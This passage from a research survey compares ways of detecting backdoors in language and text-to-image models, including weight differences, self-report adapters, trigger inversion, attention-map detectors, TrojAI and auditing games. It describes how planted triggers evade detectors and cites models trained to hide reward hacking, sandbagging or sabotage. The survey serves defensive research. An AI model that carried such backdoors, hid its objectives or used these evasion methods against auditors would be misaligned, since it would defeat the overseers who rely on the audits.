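| The same, disguised | 3 | 2,012 | 274 |
| Elon Musk, criticism | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| The same, disguised | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

Changing the trigger from a string to a topic made little difference to the weight comparison, which doesn't use inputs. The disguise defeated the other two methods but not this one. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with ordinary answers. In these controls, the weight comparison ranked payload words only 730th for music and 3,143rd for Musk, so its results reflected the backdoor and not just the subject of the prompts.

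These ranks depend on knowing which word to look for. An auditor who doesn't know would have to notice that "whale" is odd in a list that also contains words like "the", "for" and "who". The Musk payload is harder to notice because no single word identifies it. Its rank is the best rank among twelve words of criticism, such as "promises" and "reckless".

To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that take the activations as input. In these matrices, v_i is a direction to which finetuning made the model more sensitive. The researchers put every word or word piece into a neutral prompt and ranked them by how closely the activations in the early layers aligned with these directions. For the music model, the top ten included "bach", "strauss", "concerto", "handel", "sonata", "mozart" and "wagner". For the Musk model, they included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex".

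The controls produced almost the same ranks, so these lists show what the finetuning prompts were about, not what sets off the payload. The best trigger word ranked third instead of second in the music control, and second instead of first in the Musk control. The lists also included "beatles", "trump" and "zuckerberg", presumably because the training data contained ordinary answers about other musicians and public figures.

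An auditor could still combine the two kinds of list. For example, an auditor who had found both "whale" and "bach" could ask the model ordinary questions about Bach and see whether whales came up. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend testing candidates on the model but don't report such an audit.

Attaching each candidate word to unrelated prompts wouldn't be enough to find the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this with the whole vocabulary, ranking words by how much they changed the start of the answer. The best music word ranked 3,951st and the best Musk word 40,660th. Adding "Bach" to an unrelated prompt doesn't make the prompt about classical music, and the whales appear only after the first sentence of the answer, which is later than the part this test measures.

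They also tried the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which makes a model leak its training data. The highest-ranked trigger words came 4,876th for music and 4,621st for Musk. These results suggest that recovering a topic from leaked prompts may be hard, but the test also ranked the fixed string "DEPLOYMENT" only 2,950th in a model with that string as its trigger. The developers of activation-matched finetuning also found only weak signs of memorised training data in their own backdoored model.

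The weight comparison has weaknesses too. An attacker can rearrange a network's hidden units without changing what it computes, and this moved the best whale word in the «DEPLOY-7» model from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read the activations moved it to 261st. Comparing outputs still revealed the payload in both cases, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use both kinds of method. Between 20% and 50% of their finetuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest changes in the weights might be unrelated to the backdoor.

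In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token k, Khilar multiplies the weight change from finetuning, ΔW, by x(k), the activation the token produces in the base model. The size of the result, σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, measures how strongly finetuning affected the model's response to that token.

Used alone, this measure mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean finetunes gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its scores across about five clean finetunes of the same base:

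z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, the token with the highest z (leaving out punctuation and very short fragments) was part of the trigger.

Every trigger was a fixed two-word phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and no model had more than half a billion parameters. The training data also contained decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which were meant to show that the method finds the trigger rather than any unusual phrase. But each trigger word also occurs in two decoys, so it appears in the training data more often than a word that occurs in only one decoy, which could explain part of its high score.

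The method is also easy to defeat. Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty and trained eight models, covering two triggers at four penalty strengths. The method no longer found the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. To adapt the method to topics, an auditor would at least have to read more than the top token, because a topic spreads its effect over many words, as the list of composers shows, and no single word need have an extreme score.

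### Training the suspect to describe itself

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train the suspect model to describe its own behaviour in English. Their method requires the model's finetuning data. They run the model on prompts from that data and on neutral prompts, then take the difference between the two sets' average activations at each of several layers to get a behaviour direction v for that layer.

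They then train a small adapter that makes the suspect answer questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The training minimises

L = L_CE + λ_A · L_A + λ_S · L_S

The first term teaches the model to continue generic answers to such questions. These answers mention no specific behaviour. L_A pulls the activations towards v while the model answers. L_S keeps the activations close to those of a model that describes a behaviour in plain English without performing it. All three terms matter. When Kutsyk and Zieliński removed the first term, a model that had learned to switch to French gave 498 of 500 answers in French.

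The tests covered seven hidden behaviours in a model with 14 billion parameters and included a control with none. The triggers included a rare token, a personal aside in brackets and a request for a fish recipe. The aside made the model format its answer like a computer terminal, and the recipe request made it add a poisonous ingredient.

They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the payload. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for introspection adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and reuses it on new ones. The average includes the control, where the target was a harmless habit of giving thorough answers and the model scored 0.55 without any adapter. Hit rates ranged from 0.90 for the model that switches to French to 0.13 for one trained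 to answer with the former German names of cities.

Wrong answers can send an auditor after a behaviour that doesn't exist. Confident descriptions of the wrong behaviour made up 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for introspection adapters.

Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only whether an answer described the payload. They report that answers scored as correct often included an invented trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". The method therefore gives good evidence about the payload but doesn't recover the trigger concept. One likely reason is that v averages over all the finetuning prompts, including those without the trigger, so it doesn't single out the ones that set off the payload.

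An auditor with the finetuning data could often find the condition by reading it. In the fish model, about 30% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, which a careful reader would notice. Self-reports are more useful when a model has learned something that its data doesn't show. The fish model also gave harmful advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea, and some of its reports described a general preference for danger rather than poisoned recipes. It is uncertain how often the reports were this general, because independent raters agreed with a language model's judgment on only about 30% of the answers it had classed as general.

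Some evidence suggests that the reports reflect what a model has learned and not just what its data contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and made a new adapter for each. At the two earliest points, when the model had barely learned the behaviour, the hit rate was at most 0.08. Once the model had learned it, the rate rose above 0.50.

The three methods' results can't be compared directly, because one is a distance between activations, one is a word's rank and one is a share of questions. But the methods have different weaknesses. On semantic triggers, activation matching can indicate roughly what the trigger is but doesn't reveal the payload. The weight difference gives words for both, mixed with words about other subjects in the finetuning data. In self-reports, the model describes the payload in full sentences but is unreliable about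 the trigger. An auditor with the right access could take a payload from a self-report and look for it in the model's answers to the prompts that activation matching ranks highest. None of these studies tried this.

### When there is no clean model to compare with

Subtracting the base model's weights also removes anything already in the base. If the fruit model's refusal came from the original developer, someone who finetuned that model on legal documents would find changes related to law but none related to fruit. Activation matching similarly misses hidden behaviour that the reference model shares, since both models would respond to the trigger in the same way.

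Activation matching doesn't require the suspect's direct ancestor, so the auditor can try another reference model. But two models that learned separately when to refuse will differ on sensitive prompts even if neither has a backdoor. The method's developers used references from the same family to look for political censorship in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. Prompts on sensitive topics in Chinese politics scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless prompts in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 above in DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such peak. The developers conclude that the difference in Qwen2.5 came from its later training, and that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

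Self-reports had a related problem. The model trained on German city names showed signs of "German" even on neutral prompts, so subtracting its average on those prompts removed part of the behaviour. In this case, Kutsyk and Zieliński subtracted the base model's average instead. An auditor can do this only with access to a base model that lacks the behaviour.

Limited-parameter finetuning can do without a clean version of the suspect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on examples of a behaviour that they suspect it has, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere with fewer changes than a model that doesn't. They measure

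R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction p, and e(1) is the same score after training all the parameters. The fraction must be neither too small nor too large. With too few parameters no model learns anything, and with all of them even a clean model learns the behaviour.

They first trained five models with 8 billion parameters to misbehave when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The trigger concerns the model's situation, and its wording varied. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal their behaviour failed to distinguish them from clean controls.

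Kane and colleagues then trained each model and its control on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, none of which mentioned oversight. For most behaviours, updating 3% to 10% of the parameters best separated the model from its control. They also ran a version without clean controls, training each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the others. The fifth model, which leaves long tasks unfinished, had difficulty learning even that behaviour.

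Kane and colleagues next tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours that other researchers had built. Each model learned behaviours related to its hidden one more readily than the original model did. The difference was clearest when they updated 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. The training examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For instance, one model gives only favourable feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and Kane and colleagues trained it on examples of an assistant praising a bookshop manager's plan despite evidence against it.

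Kane and colleagues chose these seven models from 13, using a filter they had set in advance. They kept models that showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts with the trigger, and clearly more often than the original model did. A perfect result on these seven therefore gives little evidence about the other six, whose behaviour was weaker or less distinctive.

For behaviours already in released models, Kane and colleagues used other models or other behaviours as controls. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. When they trained it on distressed answers, 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters were enough to match full training, which wasn't true of two other models. In another experiment with Gemma, 5% was enough, so it is hard to know in advance which fraction to use.

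They also tested Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. After training 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. A large automated search had found prompts that set off the false claims but none that set off the other two behaviours. The comparison is suggestive, but safety training probably discourages insults and drug advice more strongly than false claims about code. A behaviour could therefore be slow to learn because earlier training suppressed it, even if an unknown trigger sets it off.

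Kane and colleagues give no rates of false alarms or missed behaviours. The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular kind of payload and write examples of it. It doesn't recover the trigger, so an auditor might learn that the AuditBench model is prone to undeserved praise but not that it praises only Anthropic's researchers this way.

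## Controlled tests on diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture out of random noise. Its developers take real images, mix in noise at many strengths and train a network to predict the noise in each mixture. At step t the mixture is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step, T. To draw something new, the trained model starts from pure noise at step T and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean image is left. A text-to-image model also takes a prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and cross-attention layers work out how much each part of the picture should depend on each token. These layers produce an attention map for every token. With a prompt about a cat on a sofa, the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat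 will appear.

An attacker can put a trigger in either the starting noise or the prompt. Searches can recover triggers in the noise fairly well, but those triggers are all fixed patterns. Triggers in the prompt can be semantic, and researchers have mostly tried to detect them by checking one prompt at a time.

### Triggers in the starting noise

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that draws the same pink hat whenever the starting noise has a white square in one corner. The payload could be any image, so a defender has no list of classes to try. Elijah was the first method to search for such triggers.

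The search can succeed because the model has to get rid of the trigger. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, and adding a trigger τ shifts the average to τ. The finished picture of the hat contains no white square, so the network must have learned to remove the square bit by bit along with the noise. Its predictions on triggered noise therefore shift in the direction of the trigger itself. An and colleagues look for the pattern τ that minimises

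‖ E[ M(ε + τ, T) ] − λτ ‖

Here M(ε + τ, T) is the network's prediction at the start of generation, and E is the average over random noise ε. They set λ, the share of the trigger that should show up in the prediction, to 0.5. The payload (the hat) doesn't appear in the formula, so the defender doesn't need to know it.

To decide whether a model is backdoored, they add the recovered pattern to fresh noise and generate a batch of images. They measure how much the images differ and how noisy they look, since a backdoored model should produce nearly the same image each time. They tested 151 clean models and 296 backdoored ones made with three published attacks. Accuracy was between 98% and 100%, depending on the attack and the type of model.

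Briefly retraining the model stopped the planted trigger from working, but a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target image. The researchers therefore added ordinary training images to the retraining.

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, objected that the value 0.5 is a guess that doesn't suit every attack. Their search compares the network's predictions for two samples of random noise, ε₁ and ε₂. For a network that predicts noise, it minimises

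‖ [ F(x₁) − ε₁ ] − [ F(x₂) − ε₂ ] ‖ − λ‖r‖

where x₁ and x₂ are the two noisy inputs with the candidate trigger r added, F is the network's prediction and λ is now a weight. In a backdoored model both brackets contain about the same multiple of the trigger. The subtraction cancels it, so the defender doesn't need to know the multiple. The last term rewards large patterns, because an empty pattern would also make the first term small.

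TERD tests the recovered pattern instead of the images, because a backdoor can have several very different target images. In a clean model, the search should end near an empty pattern. Mo and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the pattern moves the noise at each pixel from ordinary noise. If the pattern only shifts the average by r, the divergence is r²/2. They then take the mean and variance over all pixels. For example, a patch that covers 5% of the pixels and adds 1 to each gives a mean of 0.025 and a variance of about 0.012. A faint pattern that adds 0.5 everywhere gives a mean of 0.125 and a variance of zero. A high mean or variance is suspicious, so the test covers both small patches and patterns spread over the whole image.

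TERD classified every model correctly in a test of 100 clean and 120 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10. Elijah, with thresholds set on clean models alone, classified 22% to 68% of the models in each group correctly, far worse than in its own paper.

TERD's perfect score depended on easy triggers. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) repeated the test with the same three attacks, first using the patterns that came with the attacks, such as a grey box or a small stop sign, and then harder ones, such as a large stop sign or a warning sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method caught, with the original patterns first and the harder ones second.

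| Attack | Elijah | TERD | Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89% / 25% | 96% / 12% | 100% / 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% / 16% | 93% / 65% | 100% / 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% / 8% | 89% / 6% | 100% / 76% |

Truong and Le's method raised false alarms on at most about 4% of clean models. It extends Elijah's idea from the first step of generation to the first 50, and minimises the average of

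‖ ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t · δ ‖²

where δ is the candidate trigger, ε_θ is the network's prediction and λ_t is the trigger's share of that prediction at step t. For BadDiffusion, they derive

λ_t ≈ (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

where α_t is the ratio of ᾱ_t to its value one step earlier. At the start of generation ᾱ_t is near 0 and α_t is near 1, which makes λ_t about 0.5. An and colleagues' guess was therefore right for this attack at the one step they used. At later steps λ_t shrinks towards zero as the picture takes shape. A second stage refines the pattern by comparing two samples of noise, much as TERD does. The method flags a model if either the pattern or the resulting images look suspicious.

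Truong and Le chose the harder patterns themselves, so someone else might find patterns that defeat their method too. The formula for λ_t also differs between the three attacks, so a defender has to assume one formula or plant a trigger in a copy of the model and measure λ_t there.

All of these triggers are fixed patterns. A trigger shaped like a house is one drawing of a house, added to the noise with the same pixel values every time, and has nothing to do with the concept of a house. The searches also rely on the defender knowing the exact distribution of clean noise and knowing that the model must remove the trigger from the picture. Neither condition holds for prompts, because nobody knows the distribution of prompts that users will type and a model has no need to remove a prompt's meaning.

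### Two signs of a triggered prompt

Mo and colleagues left prompt triggers out of their study because they thought human inspection or cleaning the text encoder could easily deal with them. That may be true when the trigger is a nonsense word, but a person reading prompts would see nothing odd in a request for a cat in a garden.

Detectors for prompt triggers have mostly relied on two regularities. One is that a triggered prompt keeps producing similar pictures when the words around the trigger change. UFID makes 15 variations of each prompt, generates a picture from each variation, and flags the prompt if the pictures are too alike.

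The other regularity is in the attention maps. In an ordinary prompt, each token has its own map, but a trigger tends to make the maps of the other tokens resemble its own. *T2IShield* (2024) introduced the name "Assimilation Phenomenon" for this, along with two detectors that look for it. The simpler one, FTT, computes

F = (1/L) · Σ_i ‖ M_i − M̄ ‖

where M_i is the map for token i, averaged over the steps of generation, and M̄ is the mean of all L maps. If every token had the same map, F would be 0, so a low value is suspicious. The other detector, CDA, feeds the covariance of the maps to a trained classifier.

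These methods all use input-level detection. They need someone to type a triggered prompt, so they are more useful to a company running an image service than to an auditor with a newly downloaded model. A correct flag gives the company one triggering prompt, but not the rule that determines which prompts are triggers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look at how the maps change during generation. Every prompt ends with a special marker whose numbers summarise the whole prompt. They found that the map for this marker changes more slowly in triggered prompts than in ordinary ones, relative to the other tokens' maps. Their simpler detector adds up

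‖ M_end(t+1) − M_end(t) ‖ − average over other tokens of ‖ M_i(t+1) − M_i(t) ‖

over a few early steps and flags the prompt if the total is low. A second version also models how the maps influence one another. Both versions need only the first five or six steps, so they take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt and can stop the model before it finishes the picture. FTT takes about 3 seconds and UFID takes 47.

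### A sentence structure as the trigger

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence structure as the trigger, as others had done with text classifiers. In one of the paper's models, prompts with that structure, such as "His dog in the yard barked at the man", produce an image of the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight.

The trigger worked on 97.5% of test prompts, and more than 98% of triggered prompts got past the detectors on average. FTT flagged 3% of them, CDA 0.5% and UFID 0.75%. All three flagged ordinary prompts more often on the original model, which has no backdoor, at rates of about 10%, 6% and 15% respectively.

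UFID probably fails because swapping, adding or deleting words breaks the sentence structure that acts as the trigger, so the variations produce ordinary pictures that differ from one another.

FTT's failure has little to do with the sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues had trained the model to keep its attention maps looking normal, and when they left out that training, FTT flagged nearly all the triggered prompts. A fixed phrase planted by a different attack also evaded the three detectors, which flagged at most 4% of prompts containing the phrase. However, the phrase produced its payload only 76% of the time.

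The choice of threshold also matters. Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on five kinds of trigger, including this sentence structure. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones; guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for the second version of Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA).

| Trigger | FTT | CDA | UFID | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
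| Word | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Phrase | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Invisible character | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Sentence structure | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

FTT separated prompts with the trigger sentence structure from ordinary prompts quite well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94. But at its fixed threshold of 2.5, it found almost none of the triggered prompts. It would have found many of them with a better threshold, but a defender would need examples of triggered prompts to choose one.

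Dynamic Attention Analysis had such examples, since Wang and colleagues set its thresholds using other triggers planted by the same five attacks. Even so, its F1 score on the sentence-structure trigger was 67%. (F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) A detector that flagged every prompt would also score 67% on an equal mix of triggered and ordinary prompts. Its average F1 over the five triggers was 79%, compared with 42% for FTT, the best of the older detectors.

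The triggers in the table that are hardest to detect are the phrase and the invisible character, which are both fixed strings. So a trigger without fixed words isn't necessarily harder to detect from attention maps. But the test may make the sentence-structure trigger look easier to detect than it would be in practice, because each ordinary prompt used nearly the same words as a triggered one in a different order, whereas real users' prompts vary much more.

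### A scene as the trigger

The sentence-structure trigger depends on word order, which is a matter of form. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a trigger based on meaning, the scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The prompt can word this differently, for example by saying that a kitty went after the butterfly or that a butterfly was chased by the cat. In one example, the payload is an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new prompts describing the scene, and all of them set off the payload in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model.

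They also tested prompts that leave out part of the scene. The table shows how often these prompts set off the payload in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | 7% | 38% |
| No chase | 15% | 13% |
| No butterfly | 3% | 0% |
| No yard | 18% | 30% |
| Two parts missing | 0% | 2% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 6% | 8% |
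| Unrelated scene | 0% | 0% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL learned different boundaries for the same planted concept. Describing the trigger as "a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard" would be roughly right for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but for SDXL it would leave out many prompts that also activate the trigger, in which a butterfly flies through a garden without a cat.

The researchers then ran T2IShield's two detectors, along with UFID and the newer NaviT2I, which measures how much each token affects the network early in generation. They didn't test Dynamic Attention Analysis. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged. In the main version, the payload is a picture of several objects, like the astronaut with a horse and a backpack. In a second version, the payload is a single object.

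| Detector | Original model | Scene trigger, several objects | Scene trigger, one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 10% | 12% | 34% |
| UFID | 19% | 20% | 16% |
| FTT | 11% | 26% | 100% |
| CDA | 5% | 2% | 98% |

With several objects, every detector except FTT flagged triggered prompts about as often as it flagged prompts on the original model. FTT did slightly better, but its rate varied from 12% to 36% across random seeds. On an equal mix of triggered and ordinary prompts, the four detectors were right 40% to 57% of the time, which is close to guessing.

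However, a semantic trigger wasn't enough to hide the backdoor from FTT and CDA, and most of the protection against these two detectors came from the payload. When the payload was a single object, they flagged nearly every triggered prompt, although the trigger was still a scene that could be described in any wording. The researchers attribute the difference to attention, which spreads out when the payload contains several objects. In the single-object test, the detectors also raised many false alarms, so their accuracy on all prompts was only 80% for FTT and 88% for CDA.

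UFID's failure is harder to explain. Rewording doesn't switch this trigger off, so the variations should keep producing the same picture, which is what UFID looks for. UFID may fail because ordinary prompts also give similar pictures when only a few words change. Its accuracy on the mixed prompts was 39.5%, so if it flagged 20% of the triggered prompts there too, it must have flagged about 41% of the ordinary ones.

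The same paper repeats the test with Zhang and colleagues' sentence-structure trigger. NaviT2I flagged 83% of the triggered prompts, but its accuracy on an equal mix of triggered and ordinary prompts was 49.5%, so it must have flagged about 84% of the ordinary prompts as well.

### Finding the scene without a triggered prompt

None of these papers reports a model-level scan that recovers a concept from a text-to-image model. The only model-level defences tested against the scene trigger were meant to remove the backdoor without finding it. The attack success rate stayed above 90% after further training on ordinary captioned pictures and was 97% after pruning 30% of the network. Pruning half the network removed the backdoor but made the model's ordinary pictures much worse.

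More simply, an auditor could generate pictures from a large collection of captions and use software to check whether each picture matches its caption. An astronaut in place of a cat, for example, would stand out. Wang and colleagues used CLIP and a similar model to confirm that the payload had appeared in their test pictures.

The difficulty is the number of pictures. If one caption in a million describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, the auditor would have to generate one picture for each of about 3 million randomly chosen captions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that describes the scene. This would take about three and a half months at roughly 3 seconds per picture, which is the time FTT needs for a prompt on a single consumer graphics card.

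The search would be shorter because captions that only partly match the trigger can also set off the payload. In SDXL, a butterfly in a garden is often enough, and captions like that are presumably much more common than ones describing the full planted scene. After finding one astronaut, the auditor could change the caption one part at a time and see which changes bring back the expected picture. This could recover the concept, including how far it extends beyond the planted scene. Captions missing two or more parts would give almost no hint, however, because they set off the payload at most 2% of the time. The approach also requires a payload that clashes with the caption. If the payload were a particular brand of collar on the cat, the picture would still match its caption and the check would probably miss it.

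## Blind tests in challenges and auditing games

In most tests so far, the researchers who planted a trigger also judged whether a method had found it. They could tune the method to triggers they already knew, and they might see "fruit" in a picture that would mean nothing to someone who didn't know the trigger. In a blind test, one group plants the trigger and another searches for it without knowing what it is. The game in which Qin worked out the astrology trigger was blind, but it had only one searcher and one model. Larger blind tests come from a US government programme and from auditing games, in which people or AI agents investigate a language model that someone has trained to hide something.

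### The TrojAI rounds

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify the backdoored ones.

Each round covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers or models that answer questions about a text. The organisers published some labelled models for practice and kept the rest on servers at NIST, the US standards agency. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the servers ran without internet access. Each detector estimated the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which allowed them to adapt gradually to the hidden models. The organisers held back a further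 set of models to check for this.

The teams didn't know the trigger in any test model, but the practice models gave them a good idea of what kinds of trigger to expect. The first image round had 1,000 practice models for 100 test models. Later rounds were stricter, and one language-model round in 2024 had 11 practice models for 136 test models.

Most of the image triggers were coloured polygons. Some worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. The organisers also used Instagram-style filters, because they expected these to defeat methods that look for a compact patch. The text triggers were characters, words and short phrases. Reese and colleagues state that they tried no text trigger comparable to a filter, such as a writing style, and no round used a topic as a trigger. In later language models the payload became more abstract, but the trigger was still an exact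 word or phrase. One model, for example, answered the question and then advertised a fictional product.

Reese and colleagues tabulate the results of trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The best team's ROC-AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them. In the other two, it was 0.86 for the last round of image classifiers and 0.71 for models that detect malicious network traffic. Weaker teams sometimes did little better than chance, scoring as low as 0.61 in the image rounds.

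The table probably overstates how well inversion works. The programme had 25 detection rounds, and Reese and colleagues introduce the table as a record of where inversion succeeded. Some of the highest scores also come from methods that don't search for a trigger, such as BAIT, which searches for the payload. Another team matched BAIT's perfect score in the language-model round, which had only 12 test models, by looking for text that the model had memorised.

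### Filters and phrases

Filters were easier to detect than polygons. In the image round of September 2022, Reese and colleagues analysed 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors' accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of a model's triggers was a filter. They suggest that changing the whole image is a poor way to hide a backdoor, because small local changes are harder to spot.

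This seems to conflict with the FeatureRE study, where K-Arm missed all 20 filter models, but the TrojAI teams could prepare using practice models with filters. Many of their detectors also looked for unusual statistics in the weights instead of searching for an input. The TrojAI result is good evidence that a trigger spread over the whole input can be detected, but it doesn't show that inversion recovers one.

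In the language rounds, detection accuracy varied considerably even among fixed strings. On question-answering models, the better detectors correctly classified 91% of those with a single-word trigger and 77% of those with a phrase. On models trained for several tasks in January 2022, they correctly classified only 32% of those with one type of phrase trigger.

Detection also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. Backdoored models could enter the language-model round that BAIT won only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. Reese and colleagues later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on models that had missed this requirement. Some still did well, but the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. The same change made little difference among question-answering models, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The fruit model's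 rate was 91%, so it would also have missed the requirement. If semantic triggers tend to work less reliably than exact phrases, scores from that round are a poor guide to how well detectors would find them.

Reese and colleagues write that inversion assumes a trigger that is "consistent and small (in the feature space)". The qualifier "in the feature space" matters for concepts because prompts about fruit may all activate the same few features inside the model. A topic could therefore meet the assumption for a search over features but fail it for a search over words. No TrojAI round tested this. The report's summary says that abstract concepts as triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. That may be right, but it is a judgement about attacks described in the literature, not a result from the rounds.

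### Can other people recognise the trigger?

TrojAI scored entrants only on whether they could tell if a model had a backdoor. A separate competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether people could recognise the triggers that competitors recovered. The organisers planted 16 image-classification triggers and showed the recovered versions to 100 people, who had to choose the right trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

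Reese and colleagues report the results of one entry, FEUD, which had the second-highest average recognition rate. FEUD describes a recovered trigger in words and then uses a diffusion model to draw it.

| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | Share of people who recognised FEUD's version |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | Smiley 82%, clownfish 92%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Style | 82–100% | Jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, jellybeans 27%, wood grain 5% |
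| Object in the photo | 31–43% | Fork 85%, apple 3%, sandwich 88%, donut 76% |

The objects are semantic triggers. For example, a photo containing a fork tends to make the classifier answer "cicada", whatever the fork looks like. People recognised three of the four objects easily, although these triggers worked less than half the time. Berta and colleagues' inverted images of fruit had suggested that viewers might recognise a concept from such pictures. Here, people named the concepts without being told the answer.

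FEUD averaged 12.5% on the style triggers, the rate for guessing, and most other competitors also did badly on them. Its caption for the jellybean style was about a dog sitting in a basket with a cake. FEUD was designed for patches. A search that draws pictures may also suit objects better than styles, since a fork has a recognisable shape, while a style has to be separated from whatever it covers.

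Choosing from eight options is much easier than naming a trigger without any options. The competitors also knew these twelve triggers in advance, so the test was blind only for the viewers. The organisers kept four more object triggers secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant).

### Auditing games with people and agents

An auditing game is a broader task than TrojAI because the searchers must describe the hidden behaviour. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model in 2025 to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or doing what earns a high score in training even when it isn't what the developers want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

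Three out of four is encouraging, but the result covers only four teams and one model. The model also had a general objective rather than a rule that one condition switches on, so the teams didn't need to find a trigger. A second game from 2025 was less encouraging. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and the model's answers alone weren't enough to identify it.

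People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, paired a person with an auditing agent. The pair identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and did not flag either of two harmless models. Nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so this was an easier problem than finding a hidden rule.

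### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, making four versions for each behaviour and 56 models in total. Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents that describe it. To discourage confessions, the researchers trained both models in each pair on evasive answers and also penalised one of them for confessing.

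The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the suspect, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After investigating, it wrote ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
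| Making the model write the user's message, many at once | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer starts, many at once | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

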